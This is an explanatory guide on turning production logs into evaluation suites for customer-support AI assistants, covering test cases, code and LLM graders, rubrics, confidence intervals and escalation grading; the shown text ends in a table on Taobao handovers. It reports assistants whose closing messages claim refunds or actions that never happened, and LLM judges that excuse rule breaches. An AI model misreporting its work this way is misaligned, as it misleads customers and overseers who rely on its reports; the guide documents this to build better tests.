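# Building evaluation suites from production logs: rubrics, samples, graders and merge gates

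## What an evaluation suite built from logs consists of

An evaluation suite is a set of test cases for an AI system, together with the graders that score the results and the software that runs the tests. Programmers have long tested ordinary software in a similar way, but an AI assistant is harder to test. A large language model reads the customer's message, a set of written instructions (the prompt) and a list of tools it may use, and its reply can differ from one run to the next. Adding a sentence to the prompt can fix one kind of conversation and break another. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how teams without a suite wait for complaints, reproduce the problem by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else broke.

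Many teams take their cases from production logs, which are records of real users' conversations with the assistant. According to *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a team can use these logs to replay old interactions, find recurring failures, compare versions and measure what got worse. The paper also calls the method reactive. Logs may contain few examples of rare but critical risks and none of situations that have not yet occurred, so a suite usually needs some invented cases too.

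### From a log entry to a test case

In an invented example, an online shop's support assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month. Half the customers want to know where an order is, 30% want a refund, 15% want to cancel something and 5% report that someone has taken over their account. Each of these is an intent, meaning what the user is trying to get done.

One customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The assistant asks for the order number, looks up the order, verifies the customer's identity, retrieves the refund policy, calls the refund tool and replies that the money is on its way. The full record of this conversation is a trace. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, a report on the support assistant of a food-delivery business, write a trace as a sequence:

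(x₀, o₁, a₁, y₁, …, o_T, a_T, y_T, z)

Here x₀ is the state of the business records at the start. At each step the assistant sees o, takes an action a (a reply, a lookup or a business operation) and gets a result y. The last term, z, is the business outcome. In the kettle example, x₀ is a delivered order with no refund, and z is the same order with a $40 refund.

A trace only records what one version of the assistant did once. A test case takes a fixed starting point from the trace and adds criteria for success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) specifies a case by five things: the starting state of the database, the user's goal, the available tools, a simulated user and a set of checks hidden from the assistant. The paper's 507 cases are synthetic, but the same format suits a logged conversation. The shop restores a test database in which the kettle has arrived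 and nobody has refunded it. A second language model plays the customer and gives the order number only when the assistant asks. In the paper's refund cases, an attempt passes only if the order ends in the right state, the refund exists and no other customer's or item's record has changed.

Anthropic's guide outlines a similar refund case with a few more conditions, including a cap on the refund amount, a limit of ten turns and a rubric (the written criteria for grading a response) that covers empathy and clarity. It also gives a test for the case itself, which is that two experts in the field, working separately, should agree on whether a response passes.

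A trial is one attempt by the assistant at a case. Each trial needs a fresh copy of the starting state. Otherwise, the refund from the first trial of the kettle case would already be in the database when the second began.

Repeated trials matter because one success is weak evidence that a model handles a case reliably. Li and colleagues ran 20 trials per case on each of 18 models. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, passed 66.5% of single trials but passed all 20 on only 47.5% of cases. If every case were equally hard, it would have passed all 20 on about 0.03% of cases, so it must have been dependable on roughly half the cases and erratic or consistently wrong on much of the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, passed 51.7% of single trials and all 20 on only 10.9% of cases. Customers notice this difference in reliability, but an average pass rate hides most of it.

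### What the log must hold

| In the log | Why the kettle case needs it |
|---|---|
| All messages, in order | The case starts from the customer's own words |
| Retrieved documents | A grader can compare the reply with the policy text that the assistant had in front of it |
| Tool calls, with inputs, results and errors | They show which order and amount the refund tool received, and help to rebuild the starting state |
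| Prompt, tool definitions, model version and settings | They identify the version that produced the trace |
| Date and time | "It arrived yesterday" and a 30-day refund window depend on the date |
| Human follow-up | A staff member who later reversed or completed the refund has shown what the right result was |

Many logs lack some of the items on this list. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets open standards for software logging, has a draft standard for recording calls to language models, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Under this standard, a log should include the name of the requested model whenever it is available, but the messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in. The standard warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. A team that never switches on the opt-in fields may have a token count for the kettle conversation but no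 record of what anyone wrote.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes fuller logging at the digital bank Nubank. The bank logs every tool call with its inputs, outputs, latency and errors, and masks sensitive fields. It gives each prompt component its own version number, and it replaces or removes customers' identifying details before adding real conversations to a test set.

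The date also matters because Jiang and colleagues judge a logged failure by the policy in force when it happened, but test new versions against the current policy. If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, a refund that was correct in March may be wrong in June, and somebody has to revise the case. When the log lacks the evidence for a verdict, Jiang and colleagues record the conversation as inconclusive and count it as neither a pass nor a failure. A shop whose logs record little detail would have many inconclusive cases.

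### The transcript and the outcome

The outcome of a trial is the final state of the systems that the assistant acts on. The assistant may write in the transcript that it has refunded $40 for an order, but the outcome includes that refund only if it exists in the shop's database.

The assistant's closing message often doesn't match what actually happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs on a public benchmark of simulated customer service. In the airline and retail parts, 45 to 48% of the failed runs ended with the assistant claiming an action that had not happened. In the telecom part, where the simulated user could check the state independently, the share was 3%. Advani sorted the failures by matching phrases in the closing messages, and human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. A suite that graded only the closing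 message would miss nearly half of the airline and retail failures.

Checking the database alone is not enough either. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, points out that a final snapshot of the database cannot show whether the assistant disclosed protected information or took a prohibited action along the way. The kettle refund looks the same in the database whether or not the assistant verified the customer's identity, a serious gap for a shop with 5,000 account-takeover reports a month. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found breaches of procedure in 27 to 78% of the runs that a related benchmark had counted as successes.

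Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because assistants regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. A sensible test case for the shop checks the outcome first, then only the steps the policy requires, such as the identity check. It should not matter whether the assistant fetched the policy before or after looking up the order.

### Three kinds of grader

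A grader is whatever scores a trial. It can be code, a language model or a person, and one case can use all three.

Code can query the refunds table and compare the amount with $40. This kind of check gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it can reject a correct answer that differs slightly from the expected one. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, in part because the grading code rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%.

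An LLM judge is a language model prompted with a rubric. It can handle open-ended language, so it can assess whether the assistant explained the refund clearly in any wording. Its most important weakness here is that confident wording misleads it. Advani asked five models to tell runs with a false claim of success from runs that had truly succeeded. No combination of model and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspect than a random true one, and guessing gives 0.5. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better. Still, the shop has little reason to ask any judge whether a refund exists when it can check the database.

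Teams check the other graders against the judgement of an expert in the field. But at two minutes per conversation, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to read the shop's monthly traffic. Anthropic recommends code-based graders wherever they are sufficient, LLM judges where the task needs them, and human graders sparingly, to validate the other two.

### Regression tests and capability tests

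A regression is behaviour that was acceptable in the version now in use (the baseline) but is worse in the proposed replacement (the candidate). Regression tests check for this by covering what the assistant already handles. The assistant should pass them nearly every time, so a drop in the pass rate means that something has broken. The kettle case is a regression test.

Capability tests cover what the assistant cannot yet do reliably, and it should fail many of them at first. The shop's tests might include a case where a customer returns two of three items bought with a gift card, one of them after the refund window closed. Once the assistant passes such a case consistently, the team can move it to the regression tests. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, since early changes tend to have large effects that a small suite can detect.

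Pooling regression and capability cases in one score is a mistake. Suppose the shop has 120 regression cases and 30 capability cases. The baseline passes 119 regression cases and 6 capability cases, while a candidate passes 110 and 15. Both versions score 125 out of 150, but the candidate fails at least nine regression cases that the baseline passed. A merge gate, the automatic check that blocks a change when scores fall short, would not detect these failures if it used only the total.

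### Testing before release and scoring live traffic

Offline testing runs a candidate version on fixed cases before customers use it. Live scoring grades a sample of the current version's real conversations. The two need different graders, according to hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), a short guide for developers. Offline sets are small, often a little over 100 cases, and run so often that cost matters, which favours checks in code. Live conversations usually have no reference answer, so teams rely more on LLM judges. When live scoring finds a new kind of failure, the team adds examples of it to the offline set.

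Jiang and colleagues inspect live traffic to find failures to learn from and use a separate set of fixed tests to compare versions, and no case appears in both. One reason for the separation is that live traffic changes. In December the shop will get more questions about late parcels, and its live pass rate may change even though nobody has changed the assistant. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues used offline scores to drop unpromising versions, then launched each remaining one on 1% of traffic and increased its share later.

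### How precise a pass rate is

Suppose that a candidate passes 135 of the shop's 150 cases, or 90%. A different 150 conversations from the same log would have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the cases as a random draw from a much larger population of possible cases. The standard error is the typical amount by which the pass rate would vary from one draw to the next. For pass-or-fail scores, with pass rate p and n cases, it is

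SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/150) ≈ 0.0245

The 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE, which here is 90% ± 4.8 points, or roughly 85% to 95%. If the shop drew many such sets of cases and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so 600 cases give ± 2.4 points. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were drawn, and the grader's mistakes add further error.

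The formula works poorly for small suites and for pass rates close to 100%, which are typical of regression tests. If the assistant passes 50 cases out of 50, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if no failure were possible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated suites of 100 cases and found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a slightly longer formula that standard statistics software includes. The Wilson interval runs from about 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50, and from 84% to 94% for 135 out of 150, so the simple formula is not far off in the shop's case.

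Repeated trials do not count as extra cases. Five trials on each of the 150 cases give 750 results, and putting n = 750 into the formula would shrink the margin to 2.1 points. But five trials on the kettle conversation all test the same case, so their results tend to agree. Miller recommends averaging the trials within each case and computing the standard error across the 150 averages. The extra trials reduce the noise from the assistant's own variability, but not the uncertainty about which conversations ended up in the suite.

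The margin of error is also wider for any part of the suite than for the whole. If the 150 cases are sampled in proportion to the shop's traffic, 45 of them concern refunds, and a 90% pass rate on those has a margin of almost 9 points. Only seven or eight concern account takeovers, which is too few for a useful pass rate, so the suite cannot simply sample conversations in proportion to traffic.

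## Intents, and rubrics for correctness and tone

A team has to sort conversations, usually by the customer's intent, before it can report a pass rate for refunds or account takeovers. Each intent needs its own rubric, because a reply that works well for one kind of request can be wrong for another.

### What counts as an intent

Support teams label conversations in several ways that are easily confused with intents. A topic is the subject matter, such as kettles, and a customer who writes about a kettle may want a refund, a spare lid or advice on removing limescale. A product feature is a part of the shop's own system, such as the returns page, which customers use for both refunds and exchanges. A failure type describes what the assistant did wrong, such as inventing a delivery date.

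All of these labels help people search a log, but only the intent indicates what a good reply would have achieved. A team cannot choose a rubric by failure type, because it does not know the failure type until someone has graded the conversation.

### Drawing the list from logs

A team can begin by reading a few hundred conversations and briefly noting what each customer wanted. Software then groups the rest of the log by similarity, and people merge the groups that need the same treatment. Conversations that fit no group go into a class called "other".

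*LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the grouping step on 90,048 support chats at Oracle's cloud business. A language model splits each chat by subject and writes each concern as a self-contained sentence. The system drops repeats within a chat, so a customer who complains twice about a failed login counts once, but it keeps the same concern from different customers. It then sorts the concerns into seven service areas and turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together. A clustering algorithm looks for dense groups, and the language model gives each group a title.

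The list also has to change over time. When a new concern arrives, the Oracle system shortlists the five most similar clusters and has the model choose among them. Concerns without a match go into an "Others" pool, and the system creates a new cluster once the pool contains at least 10 similar ones. It also merges nearly identical clusters and archives small ones that have received no new concerns for 30 days.

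Clustering groups sentences by topic, so it cannot produce intents on its own. It places "My parcel never came" close to "where is my parcel?", though the first customer may want a refund. People therefore usually settle the final list of intents. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) merged product managers' categories for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, with categories a model had derived from public chatbot conversations. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chat platform, a model consolidated clusters into 44 intents, and researchers then revised the result by hand.

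About 8% of the Copilot prompts were labeled ambiguous or "other". At the shop, the same share would be 8,000 conversations a month. Putting odd requests in a separate class keeps them from distorting the pass rates of the named intents. If that class grows, the list of intents is probably out of date.

A practical rule is to split an intent when its correct replies have to meet different requirements, and to merge two intents when one rubric can grade both. "Has my order shipped?" and "where is my parcel?" belong together. "The tracking page shows a delivery, but I have nothing" needs a separate intent because the assistant has to open an inquiry with the courier. However, splitting leaves fewer cases in each intent. If the shop divides its 45 refund cases evenly among five kinds of refund, each kind has only nine, too few for a useful pass rate. Counts and colleagues use two levels, and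 the shop could do the same, with broad intents for reporting and narrower ones where the rubric differs.

### Conversations with more than one intent

Many conversations contain several requests. The Oracle chats yielded about 148,200 distinct concerns, or 1.6 per chat. Counts and colleagues found that the user's goals in each Copilot conversation included an average of 1.68 work activities. They gave each of a conversation's k activities a weight of 1/k, so that the total still equals the number of conversations. At the shop, a customer who wants a refund and a subscription cancelled would count as half a conversation under each intent.

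Fractions are useful for counting, but the shop should not use them for grading, because a customer who gets the refund but finds that the subscription has renewed will have to write again. The shop should grade each request by its own rubric and pass the conversation only if both succeed.

Sometimes the intent changes during a conversation. A customer asks where an order is, learns that it will be a week late and decides to cancel. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system at Alibaba, cuts long sessions where the intent shifts. The shop can do the same and make a second test case for the request to cancel. That case must include the earlier messages, because they contain the order number. Counts and colleagues also needed context to classify prompts such as "give me 10 more", so they gave their classifier three other prompts from the same conversation.

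Some changes in intent also make a wrong answer more harmful. A question about an order's status becomes an account-takeover report when the customer adds, "I never placed this order." A team that labels conversations by their opening message would grade this one with the wrong rubric.

### Why one rubric cannot grade all traffic

In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) expect a rubric's criteria to be explicit enough for a grader to check each one independently. At the shop, a correct refund reply needs an identity check and a reference to the refund policy, while a correct order-status reply needs neither.

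A single rubric for all the shop's traffic would fail good replies to half of it if the rubric included the identity check, and would pass a refund to an unverified stranger if it didn't. Adding "where appropriate" would leave the judge to guess the shop's policy, and Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. If the rubric required the check, a new version that demanded proof of identity from everyone would also score higher, although it would annoy 50,000 customers a month who only wanted to know where a parcel was.

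### A refund rubric in full

Anthropic's example configuration for the refund case combines four graders. An LLM judge decides whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had retrieved. A state check tests whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another grader checks for tool calls that verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The fourth enforces a limit of ten turns. The configuration also records response times and the amount of text the model processed, without grading them.

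This is a good outline, but a real suite needs tighter criteria. For example, a $100 refund for the $40 kettle would be within the cap. The rubric below adds details for the shop, with facts about the kettle case in brackets.

| Row | Part | Criterion | Grader | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcome | The order shows exactly one refund, for the correct amount [$40] | Code | Must pass |
| 2 | Outcome | No other order or customer record has changed | Code | Must pass |
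| 3 | Required step | The customer passed the identity check before the refund went out | Code | Must pass |
| 4 | Required step | The assistant retrieved the current policy before telling the customer whether a refund was possible | Code | Must pass |
| 5 | Grounding | Every claim about eligibility, amount or timing matches the retrieved policy or a tool result | LLM judge | Must pass |
| 6 | Grounding | The reply names the rule that applies [damaged on arrival, reported within 30 days] | LLM judge | Must pass |
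| 7 | Clarity | The reply gives the amount, where the money will go and when it should arrive | LLM judge | 3 |
| 8 | Tone | The assistant does not ask for anything the customer has already provided | LLM judge | 3 |
| 9 | Tone | The assistant does not blame the customer or doubt their account without evidence | LLM judge | 3 |
| 10 | Tone | The assistant's first message mentions the customer's specific problem [a cracked kettle] | LLM judge | 1 |

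A trial passes if it meets rows 1 to 6 and earns at least 7 of the 10 points in the remaining rows.

Correctness takes up the first six rows because a reply can be wrong in several largely unrelated ways. The outcome rows cover the database. The grounding rows cover whether what the assistant tells the customer is true. A statement can be false even when the outcome is right. For example, the assistant might correctly refund the kettle but say that the shop takes back anything within 90 days. The customer may rely on that false rule next time.

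A judge also needs the option of not scoring a criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, lets a judge return "cannot assess" for a single criterion. That would be the right verdict on row 5 for an old trace that lacks the policy text.

The shop should test the rubric before using it on the assistant. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known good result that passes every grader, to confirm that the case is solvable and the graders work. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a check from medical research, in which a rubric should score a response above a copy with one clinical error inserted. The shop could do the same by changing "$40" to "$400" in a good reply, or deleting the identity check from a good trace, and seeing whether the corresponding rubric row fails.

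### Turning tone into observable criteria

"Showed empathy" is hard to grade because readers disagree about what counts. The tone rows replace it with things a reader can point to in the text. Three difficult conversations show how well these rows work.

An angry customer writes in capitals that this is the second broken kettle and that the shop is run by thieves. In one possible reply, the assistant apologizes three times, says it completely understands the frustration, then asks for the order number, which the customer gave in their first sentence. This reply fails row 8, though a judge looking for empathy might pass it. A better reply acknowledges that two broken kettles in a row is not good enough, confirms the order number and asks only for what the identity check requires. The case suggests adding a criterion that the assistant should not comment on the customer's manner or tell them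 to calm down.

A customer writes that her father has died and asks to return a coffee machine that arrived after his death. For row 10, the reply has to mention the death, and one short condolence is enough. The rubric should forbid a satisfaction survey and a list of similar products, which would be harmless after the kettle refund but hurtful here. The correctness rows also don't cover this case, because row 3 calls for an identity check and the account holder is dead. The shop needs a policy for relatives, which may involve handing the conversation to a member of staff, before anyone can write a correct rubric.

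A customer who changes their mind 45 days after delivery, when the window is 30 days, should get a polite refusal, for example. Row 1 must now reflect that the correct outcome is no refund. The reply should state the refusal early, name the 30-day rule and mention any option the policy leaves open. It should avoid phrases such as "I'll see what I can do", which suggest that the answer might change. The judge should treat row 7 as not applicable, since there is no money to describe.

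Rubrics often go wrong on refusals. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges chose the response that people preferred in 1,147 pairs where the worse response looks attractive. In one pair, the user had asked for code to translate every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric rewarded a response for admitting that this was unrealistic and handling a defined subset. A model-written rubric rewarded the use of particular software libraries instead, and so favoured a response that falsely claimed to cover everything. On the safety pairs, judges that wrote their own rubrics chose correctly only 25 to 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. With human rubrics, they reached 89 to 95%. A team that lets a model write its rubrics should therefore first check the cases where the response ought to decline all or part of the request.

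### Yes-or-no criteria and scales

All ten rows are graded yes or no, although many teams rate tone from 1 to 5. The evidence mostly favours yes-or-no criteria for a test that must produce a verdict. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research assistants with 2,593 criteria, compared people's verdicts with those of LLM judges. It measured agreement with macro F1, which gives each label equal weight and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The score was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no grading, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also award partial credit.

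Part of that gap arises because chance agreement is lower with three labels than with two. If the labels are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 with two and 0.33 with three. The drop from adding partial credit is therefore less dramatic than it looks, though agreement still fell further than this would explain.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared yes-or-no and scaled criteria on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Their judge, Gemini-3-Flash, matched the reference label on 87% of conversations for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four scaled criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly on only 38 to 58% but came within one step on 85 to 93%. A one-step error can still change the result if 4 passes and 3 fails. The difference in exact agreement may come from the format, but factual accuracy may also be easier to judge than naturalness, and the experiment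 cannot separate these explanations because it had only one yes-or-no criterion.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that judges' scores on a set of dialogues were modestly more reliable on a five-point scale than on a three-point scale, and that a seven-point scale gave no consistent further gain. Reliability here means the consistency of the judge's scores, which may still differ from people's.

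Scales are still useful in live monitoring, where a team wants to notice small shifts in quality. At Alibaba, human experts used a shared rubric to rate user satisfaction in 700 sessions from 1 to 5. Their Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, so people can evidently use a five-point scale consistently if the points are well defined. Sun and colleagues also report that replacing a yes-or-no satisfaction measure with continuous scores reduced the noise in live experiments. For a merge gate, the shop is better off with several narrow yes-or-no questions, which still add up to a graded total.

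### Combining criteria into a verdict

Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders. A trial can pass when every grader passes, when a weighted total reaches a threshold, or under a mixture of these rules. Rao and Callison-Burch give a general formula for the weighted total:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / W₊

Here vᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the criterion's weight, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. A criterion with a negative weight describes an error and subtracts points when the error occurs. Scores below 0 count as 0.

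The weighted total can hide serious faults. Suppose the shop gave rows 1 to 6 a weight of 5 each, for a rubric total of 40 points. A reply that skipped the identity check but did everything else would score 35/40, or 87.5%. A reply that handled the refund safely but asked twice for the order number and left out the arrival date would score 34/40, or 85%. The unsafe reply would rank above the safe one, and both would pass a threshold of 80%.

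Requiring every row avoids this but makes the suite sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails a good reply on 3% of its decisions, and the mistakes are independent, a perfect reply passes all six judged rows with probability 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83, so about one perfect reply in six would fail. Under the same assumptions, the mixed rule would wrongly fail about 6% of perfect replies, because only two of the judged rows are compulsory and any single error in the other four leaves at least 7 points.

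Code, not the judge, should combine the verdicts on the individual criteria. Zhang and colleagues found that judges sometimes noticed a breach of an essential requirement and then excused it. In one case, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, but preferred it anyway for its better explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that a good impression on one does not influence the verdicts on the others. For the shop's rubric, this means six judge calls per trial, or 900 for one run of the 150-case suite.

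Separate verdicts also show developers what to fix. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, an assistant with a vague one-line instruction for reviewing scientific papers scored 0.47. After a model revised the instruction using the list of failed criteria, the score rose to 0.85. The same model supplied the feedback and graded the result, which may have inflated the gain, but the score also rose with a different grader, from 0.58 to 0.74.

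### Shared, per-intent and per-case rubrics

A rubric can apply to all traffic, one intent or a single case. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) tested how much this choice matters using HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. Qwen models judged a physician's answer against a deliberately bad one under four conditions: no rubric; five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness; 37 criteria shared across groups of similar questions; and criteria for the individual question.

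The question-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy across the judges, and the 37 shared criteria also beat having no rubric. The broad shared criteria produced many ties because the judges found that both the good and bad answers satisfied them.

However, the design favoured specific criteria. Dhole made the bad answers by having a model follow rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, so those answers were likely to miss whatever was particular to the question asked. A shop's bad replies tend to be on the right subject but wrong in one detail, so the advantage of specific criteria could be smaller or larger there.

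The number of criteria also matters. Zhang and colleagues gave judges random subsets of the human rubrics, most of which had four to six items. Gemini-3-Flash chose the better response 75.4% of the time with two criteria per pair, and 85.3% with up to eight. With rubrics it wrote itself, it did so only 58% of the time. Each criterion still has to be simple. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that examples and added context could bring judges closer to human graders, though the effects depended on the subject and the judge. However, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) summarises the same work as showing that complex rubrics do worse.

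*FinAutoRubric* (2026), a study of rubrics for financial research, helps explain why case-specific criteria work. When the study compared criteria without their expected values, some rubric generators covered more of the experts' points than FinAutoRubric's own method. Yet one of these generators, Qworld, agreed least with the experts' ranking of responses on all three benchmarks. Criteria need to give the grader the right answer as well as list what a response should discuss. At the shop, a reply that promised a $400 refund instead of $40 would pass "states the refund amount" but fail "states that the refund is $40".

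Writing a full rubric for every case takes a lot of work. At six criteria each, the shop's 150 cases would need 900 criteria, and somebody would have to revise many of them whenever a policy changed. Live conversations have no case-specific rubric, because nobody has seen them in advance.

A layered rubric keeps most of the benefit. The shop can apply a few global criteria to everything, such as never revealing another customer's data, and add about ten criteria for each of its four intents. Each test case then supplies only the facts in brackets, such as the amount and the applicable rule. HealthBench has a similar structure, with 34 criteria shared by many questions and others that a clinician wrote for a single question, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026).

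### How good are rubrics that models write?

Language models can draft rubrics in seconds, but in several comparisons with expert work, simple prompting has usually done poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models as judges and found that they were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Across five generation methods, the generated rubrics included only 26 to 54% of the human criteria, and 54 to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Sampling more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

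More elaborate methods do better. Dhole retrieved expert rubrics for similar questions and showed them to the model as examples. This reduced omissions and invented criteria but increased repetition. For instance, one criterion would reward a response for advising an urgent transfer to hospital and another would penalise it for failing to do so, which counts the same point twice.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) starts from five draft rubrics. It collects answers from a strong model and a weak one, and keeps the draft on which the strong model's pass rate exceeds the weak model's by the most. It then looks for gaps, partly by writing bad answers that the rubric might miss and turning their defects into new criteria. Finally, it removes criteria that favour the weak model or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

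*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write rubrics without human labels. The method rewards a rubric if a response written to satisfy it also scores well under other rubrics for the same question.

| Work | Comparison with expert rubrics | Simpler generation | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FinAutoRubric* | Share of expert criteria matched, including the expected value, on three finance benchmarks | 32.5%, 32.9%, 46.4% | 60.8%, 40.7%, 80.8% |
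| Dhole | Rank correlation of scores across 300 medical questions | 0.426 | 0.545 |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | Rank correlation over eight responses per task, average of four benchmarks | 0.359 | 0.428 |
| Chen and colleagues (*GenRubric*) | Rank correlation over eight responses per question, 700 questions | 0.434 (GPT-5.2) | 0.457 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the generated and expert rubrics put responses in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The rows are not directly comparable because Dhole scored one response per question, while the last two studies ranked several responses to the same question.

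Even the best correlations are far from 1. In the GenRubric study, the response that GPT-5.2's rubric ranked first was among the experts' top choices for only 22% of questions, and the best trained generator reached 38%. Models newer than the generators in these studies may do better. Expert rubrics are also imperfect. In Dhole's test, physicians' own answers earned on average only 37% of the available points under the physicians' rubrics.

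A shop with four intents has little reason to have a model write the whole rubric. Someone who knows the refund policy can write ten criteria in an afternoon, and a model can then suggest missing criteria or write bad replies that the rubric fails to catch. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. Asking models whether a rubric is clear can't replace that review, because *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people.

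### Grading the path as well as the result

Rows 3 and 4 of the refund rubric grade the steps the assistant took, and the other rows grade the result. Row 3 catches a skipped identity check, which the database would not reveal. Row 4 guards against answers that are right only by luck. An assistant that has learned from old examples that the refund window is 30 days may stop looking up the policy and still answer correctly, until the shop shortens the window to 14 days. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives the same reason for grading intermediate steps, which is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

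The main objection to grading steps is that it can penalize a better solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in a public benchmark where Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The benchmark counted this as a failure. Whether it should have depends on whose interests the test represents, because an airline might not want its assistant to look for loopholes even when the customer gains. If the shop objects to a particular workaround, it should forbid that workaround in both the policy and the rubric, so that the assistant doesn't fail for breaking an unwritten rule.

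Step criteria also break when the software changes. Suppose a developer builds the identity check into the refund tool, so that no refund can go out without it. A grader that looks for a separate call to the old verification tool would fail every refund, although the new design is safer. Row 3 avoids this by requiring that the customer passed the check before the refund, whichever tool ran it. This works only if the logs record the result of the check.

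Checking a path criterion can take little time or compute, as when code checks the order of two events in a trace. Asking an LLM judge to assess every step of a long conversation is slow and adds more chances for error. The shop can therefore limit its path criteria to steps that matter even when the customer gets the right result. Anthropic's ten-turn limit does not meet that standard, because a careful assistant may need twelve turns to sort out a complicated return. The number of turns is still worth recording, since a sudden rise would show that a new version wastes customers' time.

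## Grading the decision to hand over to a human

A member of staff should handle some conversations, such as the bereaved customer's request to return a coffee machine. A suite therefore has to grade whether the assistant hands over at the right moment, as well as how it handles the conversations it keeps.

### What counts as an escalation

An escalation moves a conversation from the assistant to a human, who then becomes responsible for the problem. Several other events can look similar in a log but aren't escalations. When the assistant refuses a refund 45 days after delivery, nobody else takes up the request. When it asks a clarifying question, such as what the order number is, it keeps handling the conversation. When a customer abandons the chat, the messages stop, and the log may not show whether the customer was satisfied or fed up. A link to the contact page isn't an escalation either,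 because the customer has to start over.

As with refunds, the grader should look for the transfer itself, such as a new entry in the staff queue, rather than a message promising one.

Some products can offer to escalate, as well as escalating at once or answering. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes how Fin, the support assistant of the software company Intercom, chooses among these three options. Each business writes its own guidelines, for example that anger about billing calls for immediate escalation. An early version also had fixed limits, such as never offering a human twice in a row. A suite should record an offer as a separate result, since a customer who overlooks it is still talking to the assistant.

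### Handing over too late or needlessly

An assistant hands over too late if it spends ten turns on password resets while a thief is ordering from the customer's account. It hands over needlessly if the person who takes over only has to read out a tracking page. Needless handovers show up in the staffing budget, but late or missing ones may not show up anywhere.

Many teams track the share of chats that the assistant handles without staff. This share rises when the assistant solves more problems, but also when it fails to hand over customers it cannot help and they give up. Rewarding a high share may therefore reward missed escalations.

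*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, covering 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. One group of workers supervised an AI system that handled standard requests, while the other group answered every chat themselves. The researchers matched 11,069 AI-started chats with similar chats that humans had handled throughout.

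| What happened in the AI chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the AI's abilities, and a human took over | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt, and a human took over | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor took over before the software raised an alarm | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
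| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

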